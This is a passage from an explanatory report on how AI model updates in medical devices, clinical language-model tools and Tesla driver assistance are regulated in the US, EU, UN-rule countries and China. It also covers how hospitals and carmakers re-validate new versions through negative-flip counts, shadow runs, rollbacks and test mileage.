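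### Whether a detected change matters to patients

A test that only checks whether two sets of answers differ has no correct answers to compare them with, so it can't show whether patients are better or worse off. At one endpoint, Chauvin and colleagues detected a change in the returned tokens but not in their probabilities. They think it was probably a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. A hospital could investigate such an alarm at length and find no difference in the advice.

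A swap can also make a very large difference to accuracy. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested unofficial resellers that claim to offer well-known models. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Eleven of 24 endpoints failed a test of the model's identity. The researchers caution that a difference in performance alone doesn't identify its cause. A hospital is unlikely to buy from such a reseller, but it could buy a product from a small developer that does.

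A test with fixed prompts may also miss an update that changes advice only for patients on a rare drug, if none of the prompts mentions that drug. To find out whether a change matters, a hospital has to count negative flips (cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) among the kinds of cases it sees. It can do this only if it saved the old version's answers or the provider still offers that version.

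### What drivers and radiologists can see

A Tesla owner can identify the installed software more easily than a chatbot user can identify the model. Tesla numbers its releases and provides release notes, and the software stays in the car until the next installation. With a chatbot, two requests sent to the same model alias a minute apart can reach different models. But Tesla's version number doesn't always fully describe the car's behaviour, because Tesla can switch off a feature without installing new firmware, as it apparently did with emergency braking in some cars in October 2021.

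Makers of imaging software number their releases too. A radiologist can usually find the number on the product's label or in an information menu. But the number doesn't cover the scanner's software, which can also change the AI's results, as it did in the Scottish screening service. Similarly, if a medical product uses a hosted language model through an alias, the provider can replace the model without making the product's label inaccurate.

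## What the rules require when a model is updated

The maker of a medical device or car usually decides initially whether an update is big enough to need a regulator's approval. The rules differ so much by product and country that a retrained steering network may need approval in the Netherlands but not in Texas.

### When a US medical device needs a new submission

Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through a 510(k), a submission in which the maker shows that its product is as safe and effective as one already on sale. The maker needs a new 510(k) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to what the device is for. The highest-risk devices need full premarket approval, and their makers must file a supplementary application for most changes that affect safety or effectiveness, even if the effect is not significant.

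If the maker of a 510(k) device concludes that an update isn't significant, it records the change in its own files and can release it without a submission. This leaves a lot to the maker's judgement. The tuberculosis update would have sent a laboratory 36% more tests, yet a maker could reasonably have called it a modest improvement.

Makers that expect to retrain a device can ask the FDA to authorise the changes in advance. Congress wrote this option into law in December 2022, and FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how to use it. FDA reissued the guidance under the same title in August 2025. A predetermined change control plan has three parts:

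- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make and the performance each should reach.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with the pass marks fixed beforehand.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change on its own and of all of them together.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the maker can then release the covered changes without a new application for each one. The plan can also cover updates that software makes automatically. If a maker departs from its plan, the device generally counts as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction.

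### One change under a plan

The FDA's guidance describes a hypothetical intensive care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient starts to become unstable. Its maker wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. Under the maker's plan, the retrained model must significantly reduce false alarms and keep its sensitivity within a set margin of the original device's. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose that the original detects 90% of onsets of instability and the margin is two percentage points.

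If the retrained version catches 89.5% of 1,000 onsets, it fails, because the true figure could plausibly be as low as 87.6%. The same 89.5% measured on 2,000 onsets would pass, because the low end of the plausible range would then be 88.2%. If false alarms have also fallen enough, the maker updates the labelling, tells users, documents the change and releases the new version.

Suppose the retrained model also turns out to predict instability before it begins. The maker needs a new submission to advertise this, because its plan contained no method for testing predictions. In another of the FDA's examples, a maker retrains ventilator software as planned but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. That also requires a new submission, even though the plan listed the change.

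Comparing each version with the original device is stricter than comparing it with the previous version, because it prevents small losses from adding up. With a two-point limit, five updates could lose ten points in total if each were compared with the one before, but no more than two if each were compared with the original.

The test still covers only totals. A version that caught 1,790 of the 2,000 onsets would pass even if the original had caught all 210 that it missed. Its compatibility would then be only 88%. The FDA suggests many questions for makers to answer in their plans, including how they will test high-risk subgroups. The question closest to a count of negative flips is whether the maker will rerun earlier patients' data on the new model and report clinically meaningful differences.

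The guidance also leaves the pass marks to the maker and the FDA's reviewers. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither US nor EU rules specify which metrics should trigger an update or a rollback, or how much loss is acceptable. The researchers applied numerical rules to a sepsis model through 11 rounds of training. Eight versions passed outright, and the last failed, with its sensitivity down to 0.428, below the minimum of 0.65. The researchers chose these limits for illustration, but a maker whose plan had no such number would have more room to argue for releasing that version.

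### What the maker should tell clinicians

The FDA recommends that the labelling of a device with a plan warn users that updates may change the device's performance, inputs or use. As the maker releases changes, it should describe what it changed, how well the device now performs and what data it used. It should also explain how users will learn of changes, for instance through a version history.

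The FDA also suggests asking whether the device will show its version when a clinician reviews an output, whether users can decline an update or read the new labelling before installing it, and whether the maker has criteria for rolling an update back.

In FDA guidance, "should" means a recommendation. Congress has allowed the agency to require particular labelling as part of a plan, along with notification if the device doesn't function as intended. Even then, the information goes to the hospital that bought the device, and the guidance doesn't require the hospital to pass it on to the nurse who answers the alarm.

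### Decision support outside device law

Much of the software that advises clinicians is not legally a medical device. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets that exclusion. To qualify for it, software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information such as patient records or guidelines, and must support a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the professional must also be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

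The FDA relaxed its reading of these conditions in January 2026. Under its 2022 guidance, software that gave a single recommendation instead of several options counted as a device. The agency will now generally not enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA did not define "clinically appropriate", Arnold & Porter notes.

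The FDA also no longer lists time-critical decisions among the features that make software fail the condition about supporting a professional, the National Law Review reports. Software that produces a deterioration score could still be a device for another reason, for example because a physician cannot check how the model reached the score. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls it unusual that the FDA made such changes without asking for public comment.

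If a tool falls outside device law, its supplier can replace the model without a submission, a plan or labelling. An update could also make the tool a device, for example if the old model gave reasons that a physician could check and the new one gives only a conclusion. The supplier would have to notice this change in legal status itself.

Another federal rule partly filled this gap. From January 2025, ASTP, the health technology office, required certified suppliers of health records to give hospitals an up-to-date, plain-language description of each predictive model they supplied, including its validation and update schedule. The rule did not require a separate notice for each update, and a hospital that bought a tool from another company could not count on receiving a description. In December 2025, ASTP proposed dropping the requirement as part of a wider cut in certification rules. Without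 it, a hospital would have to get this information through its contract.

### Medical devices in Europe

Under European device law, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is generally a device, even if a doctor can review its recommendations. Most such software needs a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that governments authorise to assess products.

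A maker must judge whether each new release changes the device significantly. *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff, explains that a significant change requires a new conformity assessment before the maker sells that release. A hospital that retrains a supplier's model for a purpose outside the supplier's plan takes on the manufacturer's legal responsibilities.

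The EU's device regulation has stricter rules for identifying software than US guidance does. A change to the software's performance, safety, intended use or interpretation of data requires a new device identifier, and the regulation gives modified algorithms as an example. A bug fix requires only a new production identifier. A hospital that recorded both identifiers could usually tell that a model had been retrained, but not how its behavior had changed.

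The rules discourage updates to older products. Many medical devices certified under the previous EU directives can stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, but only if their makers don't significantly change the design or purpose. A company may therefore prefer to keep an old model unchanged, even if retraining would improve it.

The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan in its original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance don't count as substantial. This resembles the US plan, but Afdideh and colleagues observe that the term remains ambiguous. The provider must describe any predetermined changes in the instructions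 for use, so a hospital would know what might change but not necessarily when.

These high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as 2 August 2028. A separate proposal from December 2025 would exempt medical devices from direct application of most high-risk rules. Under any of these timetables, a maker that updated a device in December 2026 had to satisfy only the device regulation.

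Regulators are trying to align their approaches. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, whose members include the US and the EU, has issued guidance on change control plans for software, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). Such guidance has no legal force until a country adopts it.

### The 2021 letter to Tesla

US carmakers certify their own vehicles. No federal regulator approves a driver assistance system before sale, or an update to it before release. The carmaker's main duty arises when an update repairs a safety defect.

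In August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation of Autopilot after Teslas repeatedly hit parked emergency vehicles. Morris (2021), in *Safety officials want to know why Tesla didn't issue a recall*, puts the total at 12 crashes. In late September, without filing a recall, Tesla sent out an update that helped Autopilot detect flashing emergency lights in the dark, alert the driver and change the car's speed.

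In a letter of 12 October, NHTSA (2021) reminded Tesla that a carmaker must report a safety defect within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, about it. The duty applies even if the carmaker has already sent out a wireless update that reduces the danger. NHTSA asked Tesla for several things:

- the dates of every release of the update, including any that ran in the background without controlling the car
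- the incidents on the road that had prompted it
- an assessment of whether the update would have changed the timing or outcome of each crash under investigation
- a statement of whether Tesla would file a recall and, if not, its technical or legal reasons

Morris reports that NHTSA considered the old behaviour a defect that should have triggered a recall. The agency was more careful in the letter itself, where it stated the general duty and asked for Tesla's reasons. The difference matters because an improvement doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective. Treating every improvement as an admission of a defect would give carmakers a reason to delay improvements, but treating none that way would let them repair dangerous faults without telling anyone. The agency's questions about past crashes were a sensible way to distinguish repairs of dangerous faults from other improvements.

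Later that month, Tesla filed a recall for its withdrawn FSD Beta release (21V-846). NHTSA's investigation of the emergency-vehicle crashes led to a recall of about two million cars in December 2023, over how Autosteer keeps drivers attentive. In April 2024 the agency opened an inquiry into whether the recall's remedy worked. It noted that Tesla had also released related updates outside the recall, and said it would consider why they were not included.

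A recall gives the public unusually good information about an update. The carmaker must describe the fault, the affected cars and the remedy, and must write to owners. But it can mail those letters up to 60 days after filing, which explains why Tesla planned to send its letters about the false braking and the rolling stop so late.

No federal rule requires a carmaker to explain an update to drivers if the update fixes no acknowledged defect. The carmaker can reuse the previous version's release notes for a retrained network that turns more sharply or brakes later. Companies report the software version under NHTSA's standing order on crash reports, but they can claim that it is confidential, so outside researchers often can't see it.

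### UN rules for updates and driver assistance

The EU, Japan and many other countries apply UN vehicle regulations, under which an authority approves each type of car before sale. UN Regulation 156 covers software updates, and the EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. Each carmaker needs a system for managing updates, which the authority audits and certifies for up to three years. Before releasing an update, the carmaker must assess whether it could affect any approved system. If an approval needs extending, the carmaker must go back to the authority, which can require new tests.

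The regulation also introduced a software identification number for each approved system, such as the steering. An inspector can use this number to check whether a car runs approved software. But the carmaker has to change it only if an update leads to an extended or new approval. A retrained network that stays within the existing approval can keep the old number, so two cars with the same number may drive differently.

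Drivers have clearer rights to information about updates than anyone has under the medical rules. Before a wireless update starts, the carmaker must tell the driver its purpose, any changes to the car's functions, how long it will take and what won't work in the meantime. Afterwards, the carmaker must report whether the installation succeeded and describe the changes. If the installation fails, the car must return to the earlier version or to a safe state.

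These duties would rule out a completely unannounced update, but they would still allow a notice that tells the driver little. A carmaker can issue one notice for a group of similar updates. It could also plausibly argue that a retrained network performs the same function as before, even if it handles some junctions worse. A driver who dislikes a successful update has no right to reverse it.

UN Regulation 171 sets requirements for driver assistance, including when a system must prompt the driver to hold the wheel. It also requires carmakers to monitor their systems on the road and report to the authority. In January 2026, a working party endorsed the draft of a newer UN regulation on automated driving, which requires a documented safety case and monitoring in service. It covers cars that drive without a supervising driver, so it doesn't change the duties for Level 2 updates.

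### How Europe's approval of Full Self-Driving treats new versions

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) doesn't comply with UN Regulation 171. In *Article 39*, the published safety case for its European application, Tesla explains that a neural network trained to imitate good drivers is incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". The company asked for five exemptions. These would let the system start manoeuvres without asking drivers to hold the wheel, both on motorways and on other roads, and start them even if the driver seemed inattentive. The system could also corner harder than the regulation allows and sometimes exceed the detected speed limit to match traffic.

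Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law permits exemptions for new technology if the carmaker shows that the technology is at least as safe as the standard rules require. A national authority can grant a provisional approval for its own territory, which other countries can choose to accept. The Dutch authority, RDW, gave the first such approval for Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in 2026.

An approval covers the system the carmaker described to the authority. Under the general approval law, Tesla must tell RDW without delay if anything in that description changes. RDW then decides whether to amend the approval, with or without new tests, or to require a new approval. So a European update that changed the attention warnings or the speed rules would probably need RDW's agreement. Tesla could make the same changes in the United States without asking for approval.

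It is less clear how a retrained network fits this scheme, because the description may stay accurate even when the system drives differently. Much of Tesla's evidence also combines software versions. The company reports nearly two billion miles on the system in 2025 and breaks down its collision rates by road type, who was in control, and period. It does not list software version as a category, although a quarter can include several releases.

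The European tests are closer to the evidence an authority would want for a particular release. Tesla's engineers drove more than 793,000 miles in eight countries without a collision that the company attributes to the system. If those drives are typical, the true rate is probably below one such collision per 264,000 miles. Repeating that mileage for every release would be slow, but without it an authority has to judge how much of the earlier evidence still applies to the new version.

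### China's limits on wireless updates

China tightened its rules after carmakers began releasing driver assistance updates very often. In February 2025 its industry ministry and market regulator issued a joint notice on approvals, recalls and wireless updates. Carmakers must file updates with the ministry before sending them out. If an update changes a vehicle's main technical parameters, they must also seek a change to the vehicle's approval. They may not use an update to hide a defect or avoid a recall.

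Three people died on 29 March 2025 when a Xiaomi SU7 crashed on a motorway shortly after its driver assistance had been in use. On 16 April the ministry called in about 60 companies and, according to minutes that circulated in the press, told them to send updates less often, stop testing unfinished features on customers, and treat emergency updates as recalls that need approval.

A mandatory national standard on software updates took effect for new vehicle types in January 2026. Like UN Regulation 156, it covers update management, software identification and information for drivers. In September 2025 the ministry published a draft safety standard for driver assistance, planned to take effect in 2027.

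Of these jurisdictions, only China discourages frequent updates as such. Less frequent updates give drivers more time to learn how each version behaves. But carmakers may then put more changes into each update, and larger changes are harder for drivers to understand.

### A general-purpose model beneath a clinical tool

Suppose a hospital buys an assistant that reads patients' notes and suggests tests, with reasons that a physician can check. A small company built the assistant on a hosted language model, which the assistant calls by an alias. The provider then points the alias at a new version of the model.

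If the tool meets the conditions for unregulated decision support, the small company needs no approval for the change and has no duty under device law to test it. Device law generally doesn't apply to the model's provider either, because it doesn't make a medical product. Neither company has a federal duty to notify the hospital, and the small company may not know that the model has changed. The physician is responsible for checking each suggestion, but if the new version stops recommending a test, there is no suggestion for her to check.

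European rules cover part of this gap. The tool would probably count as a medical device in the EU, so its maker would remain responsible for its performance after the model changed. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must also give up-to-date documentation to companies that build on those models. But the Act doesn't require advance notice of each update, and general documentation is unlikely to mention which tests the model has stopped recommending.

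In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency recognises that such a device may change when another company updates the underlying model. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA says the device's maker must evaluate the finished device, not just the model, and asks how makers could detect and respond to outside updates.

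The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices is only a request for comments. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) notes that the FDA paper contains 26 questions and proposes no change of policy. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. If so, the language models that US clinicians consult today are all outside device review, and new device rules would protect those clinicians' patients only if the FDA also brought some of these models under review.

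### Objections to heavier approval

Manufacturers and their allies argue that stricter rules would delay useful products and repairs. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, criticises the FDA's idea of rating devices by how independently they act and how serious an error would be. The Chamber supports considering both factors, but warns that "abrupt category lines" could impose very different burdens on similar products and lead makers to design around the lines instead of reducing risk. It wants requirements to rise gradually with risk, and clearer examples of when a trial in the background provides enough evidence.

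This concern is reasonable, and it applies to updates as well as new products. If a "significant" change needs months of review and a smaller one needs none, the maker has an incentive to split a retraining into several modest releases or describe it as minor. A predetermined plan reduces that incentive, because the maker can get a large change approved before the change is ready. Covington notes that the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for better monitoring afterwards. A hospital would gain little from that trade if its monitoring couldn't tell one version from the next.

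Others, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA's 2022 guidance on decision support exceeded the agency's authority by imposing conditions that Congress had not, as Covington recounts. The FDA relaxed the guidance somewhat in 2026, in a revision that its commissioner said was meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency has received more than 500 comments on the generative AI paper, with conflicting advice, so further changes could tighten or loosen the rules.

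NHTSA holds that a defect triggers the recall duty even when the repair is a wireless update. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has called the word "recall" "anachronistic and just flat wrong" for such updates, and it does suggest a trip to a workshop. The duty causes little delay, since a carmaker can send out the repair first and file within five working days. Tesla did roughly this with the false braking in October 2021. Delay is a stronger objection in Europe and China, where some updates need approval before release and a safety repair could have to wait.

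### Who must test, approve and tell

The table summarises the duties for an update to a product already in use, as of December 2026. "Maker" means the company that sells the finished product.

| Sector | What triggers a duty | Who tests | Who approves | Notice to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical device without a change plan | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change of purpose | Maker | FDA, before release | Updated labelling |
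| US medical device with a change plan | A change listed in the plan | Maker, following the protocol | FDA, when it authorises the plan | Description of the change recommended |
| US decision support outside device law | Nothing under device law | Nobody has to | Nobody | None under device law |
| EU medical device | A significant change | Maker | Usually a notified body, before release | Updated instructions and a new identifier |
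| US driver assistance, safety defect | The maker knows, or should know, of the defect | Maker | Nobody before release | Recall letter within 60 days of filing |
| US driver assistance, any other change | Nothing | Nobody has to | Nobody | None |
| Driver assistance under UN rules | Any update, with further duties if it affects an approval | Maker, and the authority if it requires tests | National authority, if an approval needs extending | Before and after a wireless update |
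| Driver assistance in China | Any update | Maker | Ministry, if main technical parameters change; otherwise a filing | Required by the 2026 standard for new vehicle types |

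## How re-validation is done and what it costs

Re-validation means testing a changed system again, for its intended use and place, before relying on it. Five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand gave joint advice on this in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024). They say a clinic should consider testing an AI tool on its own patients before using it, and should repeat the test after any relevant change to the AI or to the equipment that supplies its data. The clinic can't assume that a new version will bring the benefits its manufacturer intends locally. The societies also want clinics to re-evaluate every model at least once a year, even without an update.

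A product's accuracy at a particular clinic can differ from the supplier's overall figure. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system* tested one product across BreastScreen Norway. Its AUC was 0.927 on images from Siemens machines and 0.895 on those from GE machines. The women screened at those centres may also have differed, which could explain part of the gap, but a clinic with GE machines would still be wrong to expect the average.

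Suppose that a breast screening service examines 10,000 women a year, and its supplier announces a new version of the software that reads mammograms.

### Keeping the old version

To count negative flips, the service first needs a working copy of the old version, or at least its saved scores for a fixed set of cases. Saved scores are cheaper, but the service can't use them to compare the two versions on kinds of patients missing from that set.

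The service should also record the threshold and the scanner's software version. If it uses a language model, it should save the prompt and the documents the model can search. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, recommend keeping prompts under version control, as programmers do with code, and retesting them whenever the model changes.

### How many stored cases are enough

Next, the service runs both versions on stored images from women whose diagnosis it knows. Suppose the new version misses a share *p* of the cancers that the old one caught. The chance of seeing no new misses among *n* such cancers is

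$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. If the service sees no new misses, it can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To get that limit down to 1%, it needs 300 cancers.

Larsen and colleagues studied 117,709 Norwegian examinations, which included 737 screen-detected cancers. At that rate, finding 300 cancers would take about 48,000 examinations, or nearly five years at this service. If the test does find new misses, the service needs more cancers to support the same limit.

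| New misses found | Cancers needed for a 1% limit | Examinations at Norway's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 48,000 |
| 1 | 474 | 76,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 101,000 |
| 5 | 1,051 | 168,000 |

These figures are slightly too low, because the old version will have missed some of the cancers and those can't become new misses.

The software needs to read only the 300 examinations with cancer and perhaps 2,000 without, out of the 48,000, which it can do quickly. Most of the cost is in collecting the cases and checking the diagnoses. Five services of this size could pool a year's cancers and use the same archive for several updates. The archive would slowly go out of date as machines and patients changed, which is why the radiology societies want clinics to use fresh cases for their periodic tests.

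The test is weakest for interval cancers, on which the two Transpara versions disagreed most. There were 200 of these among the same Norwegian examinations, so collecting 300 would mean gathering about 177,000 examinations and then waiting up to two years for the diagnoses.

### Counting flips by severity and subgroup

A service that accepted no new misses would reject many good updates. At the rates Larsen and colleagues found, four or five of every 300 screen-detected cancers would lose the top score and about 24 would gain it. The service should decide before the test how many losses, and of what kind, it will accept in return for such gains.

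Brady and colleagues suggest judging an error by how often it happens, how likely staff are to notice it, how likely they are to correct it and what happens to the patient if they don't. By that standard, it matters less if the new model fails to mark a large, obvious tumour that the old one marked than if it fails to mark a faint one. A radiologist therefore has to review the cases whose category changed. If these were 5% of 2,300 cases and each took three minutes, the review would take about six hours.

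Checking subgroups separately requires more cases. If the 300 cancers come equally from four types of machine, finding no misses for one type only puts an upper limit of 4% on its miss rate. Lowering that limit to 1% for every type would take 1,200 cancers, or 19 years at this service. A single service can realistically check only one or two subgroups, so it should pick those the update seems most likely to affect.

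### Resetting the threshold

The service can make a first adjustment without knowing any diagnoses. It runs both versions on recent examinations and picks a threshold for the new version that flags the same share of women as the old version. With 4,000 examinations and a flag rate near 10%, it would know that rate to within about one percentage point. The new threshold would cancel a simple shift in scale, like the one in Lunit's tuberculosis software.

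Alternatively, the service could pick the threshold that catches the same share of cancers, which requires cases with known diagnoses. If the new version separates sick from healthy women better, the service should find more cancers for the same work if it keeps the flag rate the same, or as many cancers for less work if it keeps the sensitivity the same. Clinicians should make that choice, since a supplier's default may not suit them. Ciurescu and colleagues compared recall rates with and without AI in six studies, and the ratio ranged from 0.79 to 1.13. They think whether AI raises or lowers recall rates depends on the threshold and on how clinics settle disagreements, not on the algorithm.

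A threshold usually performs slightly better on the cases used to choose it than on new ones. The service could choose the threshold on half of its 300 cancers and check it on the other half, but with only 150 cancers, a measured sensitivity of 90% would be uncertain by about five percentage points either way.

### Running the new version in shadow

In shadow running, the new version scores live cases, but its output isn't used in care. *High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) explains that this tests speed, reliability, compatibility with the hospital's data and accuracy on incoming cases. Shadow running can't show how the output will change clinicians' decisions or workload, because clinicians never see it.

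Shadow running reveals a shift in scores much sooner than it reveals missed cancers, because every examination has a score but few contain a cancer. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes the NHS trial that showed Google's software needed a new threshold. The trial covered 9,266 cases, which probably included fewer than 100 cancers.

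Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues (2024) ran a different product silently for eight months at a Birmingham screening service (*A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers Recalled and Not Recalled*). Human readers recalled 416 women, of whom 78 had cancer. Even if the product had flagged all 78 cancers, its true miss rate could still be nearly 4%.

Shadow results can also understate the new version's accuracy. If only the new version flags a woman, nobody recalls her, and a real cancer may count as a false alarm until she develops symptoms. Smith and colleagues reduced this problem by reviewing cases where the software and the readers disagreed. Such a review may find a probable cancer in a woman whose care the trial wasn't supposed to affect, so the service needs to decide beforehand when it will recall someone.

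### Limited release, monitoring and rollback

Releasing the new version at one or two sites is the first step that shows how staff respond to it. They may ignore its new marks, or trust it on cases where only the old version was reliable. Staggering the start dates across sites makes it easier to separate the update's effect from seasonal changes. Like a short shadow run, a small release covers too few cases to detect rare misses.

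For monitoring, Brady and colleagues suggest tracking how often the software flags a finding each month, rerunning a fixed set of cases, and comparing the software's output with the radiologist's final report. This comparison has a serious weakness, because when a radiologist follows a wrong suggestion, the report matches the output and the error is counted as a success. The societies also recommend watching for examinations that the software fails to process. They acknowledge that building continuous monitoring in-house would cost too much for most institutions.

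A rollback requires an old version that staff can still install, a trigger agreed in advance (such as a flag rate outside 8% to 12% for a week) and someone on duty with the authority to act. A rollback doesn't undo decisions that clinicians have already made. The service can find the affected patients only if it stored the version number with every result.

### Five tests in Moscow

Moscow's radiology centre retested Celsus, a Russian AI mammogram reader, as its developer updated it. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (Vasilev, Rumyantsev et al., 2025) reports that the centre ran successive versions on 100 examinations, half of them abnormal. To pass, a version needed an AUC of at least 0.81, and no measure could fall more than 10% below the value its developer claimed.

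| Version | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14.0 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.84 | Failed |
| 0.15.0 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.84 | Passed |
| 0.16.0 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.86 | Passed |
| 0.17.0 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.78 | Passed |
| 0.18.0 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.93 | Passed |

The first test used only 100 cases, but it kept a weak version out of the city's clinics, and the developer improved that version within about a month.

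The last update, version 0.18.0, is more ambiguous. It missed three or four more of the 50 abnormal cases than version 0.17.0, but raised seven or eight fewer false alarms. It passed because the testers compared its sensitivity with the developer's claim of 0.82, not with the previous version's 0.92. With so few cases, the extra misses could be due to chance. They could also come partly from the threshold, which the testers chose again for each test using the same 100 cases. The testers used those cases for five tests and sent the developer a report along the way, so the developer could have fitted the software to the test, even unintentionally.

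The centre repeated the test only when the developer changed the model's architecture or functions, not when it corrected coding errors. This saved work, but a minor correction that introduced a fault would have reached Moscow's clinics without a repeat test. Tesla's false braking in October 2021 came from a fault of this kind, in the software around its neural networks.

Monitoring covered 593,261 examinations at 112 facilities. The average share of examinations with technical defects, mostly incomplete analysis of the images, fell from 9.0% to 1.0%. An expert also reviewed 20 randomly chosen examinations a month, and later 80. Only about three in 80 were suspicious enough to suggest a biopsy, so this review could hardly have detected a rise in missed cancers.

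The expert's scores dipped in months 15 and 16, which Vasilev and colleagues attribute to a change of reviewer. But version 0.17.0 also arrived in month 15, so the dip could reflect a stricter reviewer, a worse version or both. Having the new reviewer score the old version's output on the same examinations would have helped to separate the two effects.

### A release gate with fixed rules

AEGIS, the system that Afdideh and colleagues built, replaces case-by-case judgement with numerical rules. It tests every new version of a model on a fixed set of patients never used to train it. It then approves the version, approves it with extra monitoring, sends it to clinicians for review or rejects it. A separate alarm warns if the version already in use appears to be at risk.

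The fixed set for the sepsis model held 4,067 patients. To provoke different decisions, the researchers mixed in patients from a second hospital in round 6 and fed in deliberately distorted data in rounds 8 and 10. The other rounds used clean data from the original hospital.

| Round | Sensitivity | Specificity | Decision on the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.723 | 0.933 | Approve |
| 6 | 0.809 | 0.881 | Approve with extra monitoring |
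| 7 | 0.702 | 0.950 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 0.697 | 0.956 | Approve |
| 9 | 0.824 | 0.856 | Approve |
| 10 | 0.428 | 0.999 | Reject |

The version from round 7 went to review because its sensitivity was 2.1 percentage points below the first version's, more than the permitted 1.5. The version from round 8 was 2.6 points below, yet AEGIS approved it. Under the published rules, it should have gone to review too. This apparent mistake in applying the rules shows why a hospital that automates its release decisions still needs someone to check them.

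The permitted loss of sensitivity is also so small for a set of this size that chance alone could easily cause it. If sepsis was as common in the fixed set as in the first training data, the set had about 360 sepsis patients, and a loss of 1.5 points would mean missing about five more of them.

Round 9 shows a bigger gap in the rules. Between rounds 8 and 9, the share of patients without sepsis whom the model flagged rose from 4.4% to 14.4%. A ward that switched from the first version to the second would have had more than three times as many false alarms, but AEGIS approved the new version because specificity only had to stay above 0.60. A limit on how much specificity may change between versions would have caught this.

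Afdideh and colleagues also applied AEGIS to a model that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans. They scored it by how well its outline overlapped an expert's, where 1 is a perfect match. The fixed set contained 200 patients scanned after treatment. When the researchers added scans from before surgery to the training data, the score on the fixed set first reached 0.742, then fell to between 0.698 and 0.723, and AEGIS rejected the last five versions. Four of those five scored at least 0.90 on incoming scans from before surgery. A hospital that mostly plans operations might have preferred one of them, so the choice of patients for the fixed set can decide which updates pass.

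### Replay, simulation and road miles

A carmaker can test an update by running camera footage from recorded drives through the old and new versions and looking for places where they would steer or brake differently. This is cheap and good at finding changes in what the car detects. But once the new version would have steered differently, the footage no longer shows what the cameras would have captured.

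Simulation avoids that problem by redrawing the scene as the simulated car moves, and it lets engineers repeat a rare event thousands of times. The results depend on how realistic the simulated road users, weather and cameras are, and a simulator can't test a hazard that nobody thought to include. A carmaker can also run new software in the background of customers' cars. Like a hospital's shadow run, this is limited in what it shows about people.

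Driving on real roads tests everything together, but takes far more miles than most releases allow. By the same 3/*n* rule, engineers need three million miles without a particular fault to be 95% confident that it occurs no more than once per million miles.

| Cars running the new version | Miles per car per day | Days to reach three million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 test cars | 300 | 100 |
| 1,000 customers' cars | 30 | 100 |
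| 10,000 customers' cars | 30 | 10 |
| 100,000 customers' cars | 30 | 1 |

If a new version is released every four weeks, the 100 test cars cover only 840,000 miles between releases. Even if they recorded no faults, the true rate could still be as high as 3.6 per million miles, and the count starts again with the next version. If an update doubled the fault rate from one to two per million miles, engineers would need about nine million miles of testing to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, even if they knew the old rate exactly.

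Customers' cars accumulate test miles quickly, so carmakers have good reason to release updates in waves and pause if something goes wrong. But this makes the first customers part of the test, whether or not they realise it, and carmakers can count a fault only if the car or driver records it.

Testing known trouble spots is much more efficient. About 30 clean passes by a particular lane divider are enough to rule out that the car steers towards it on one pass in ten or more. Like a hospital's archive of cancers, known trouble spots concentrate rare cases in a small test. This method doesn't help with trouble spots that nobody has found yet.

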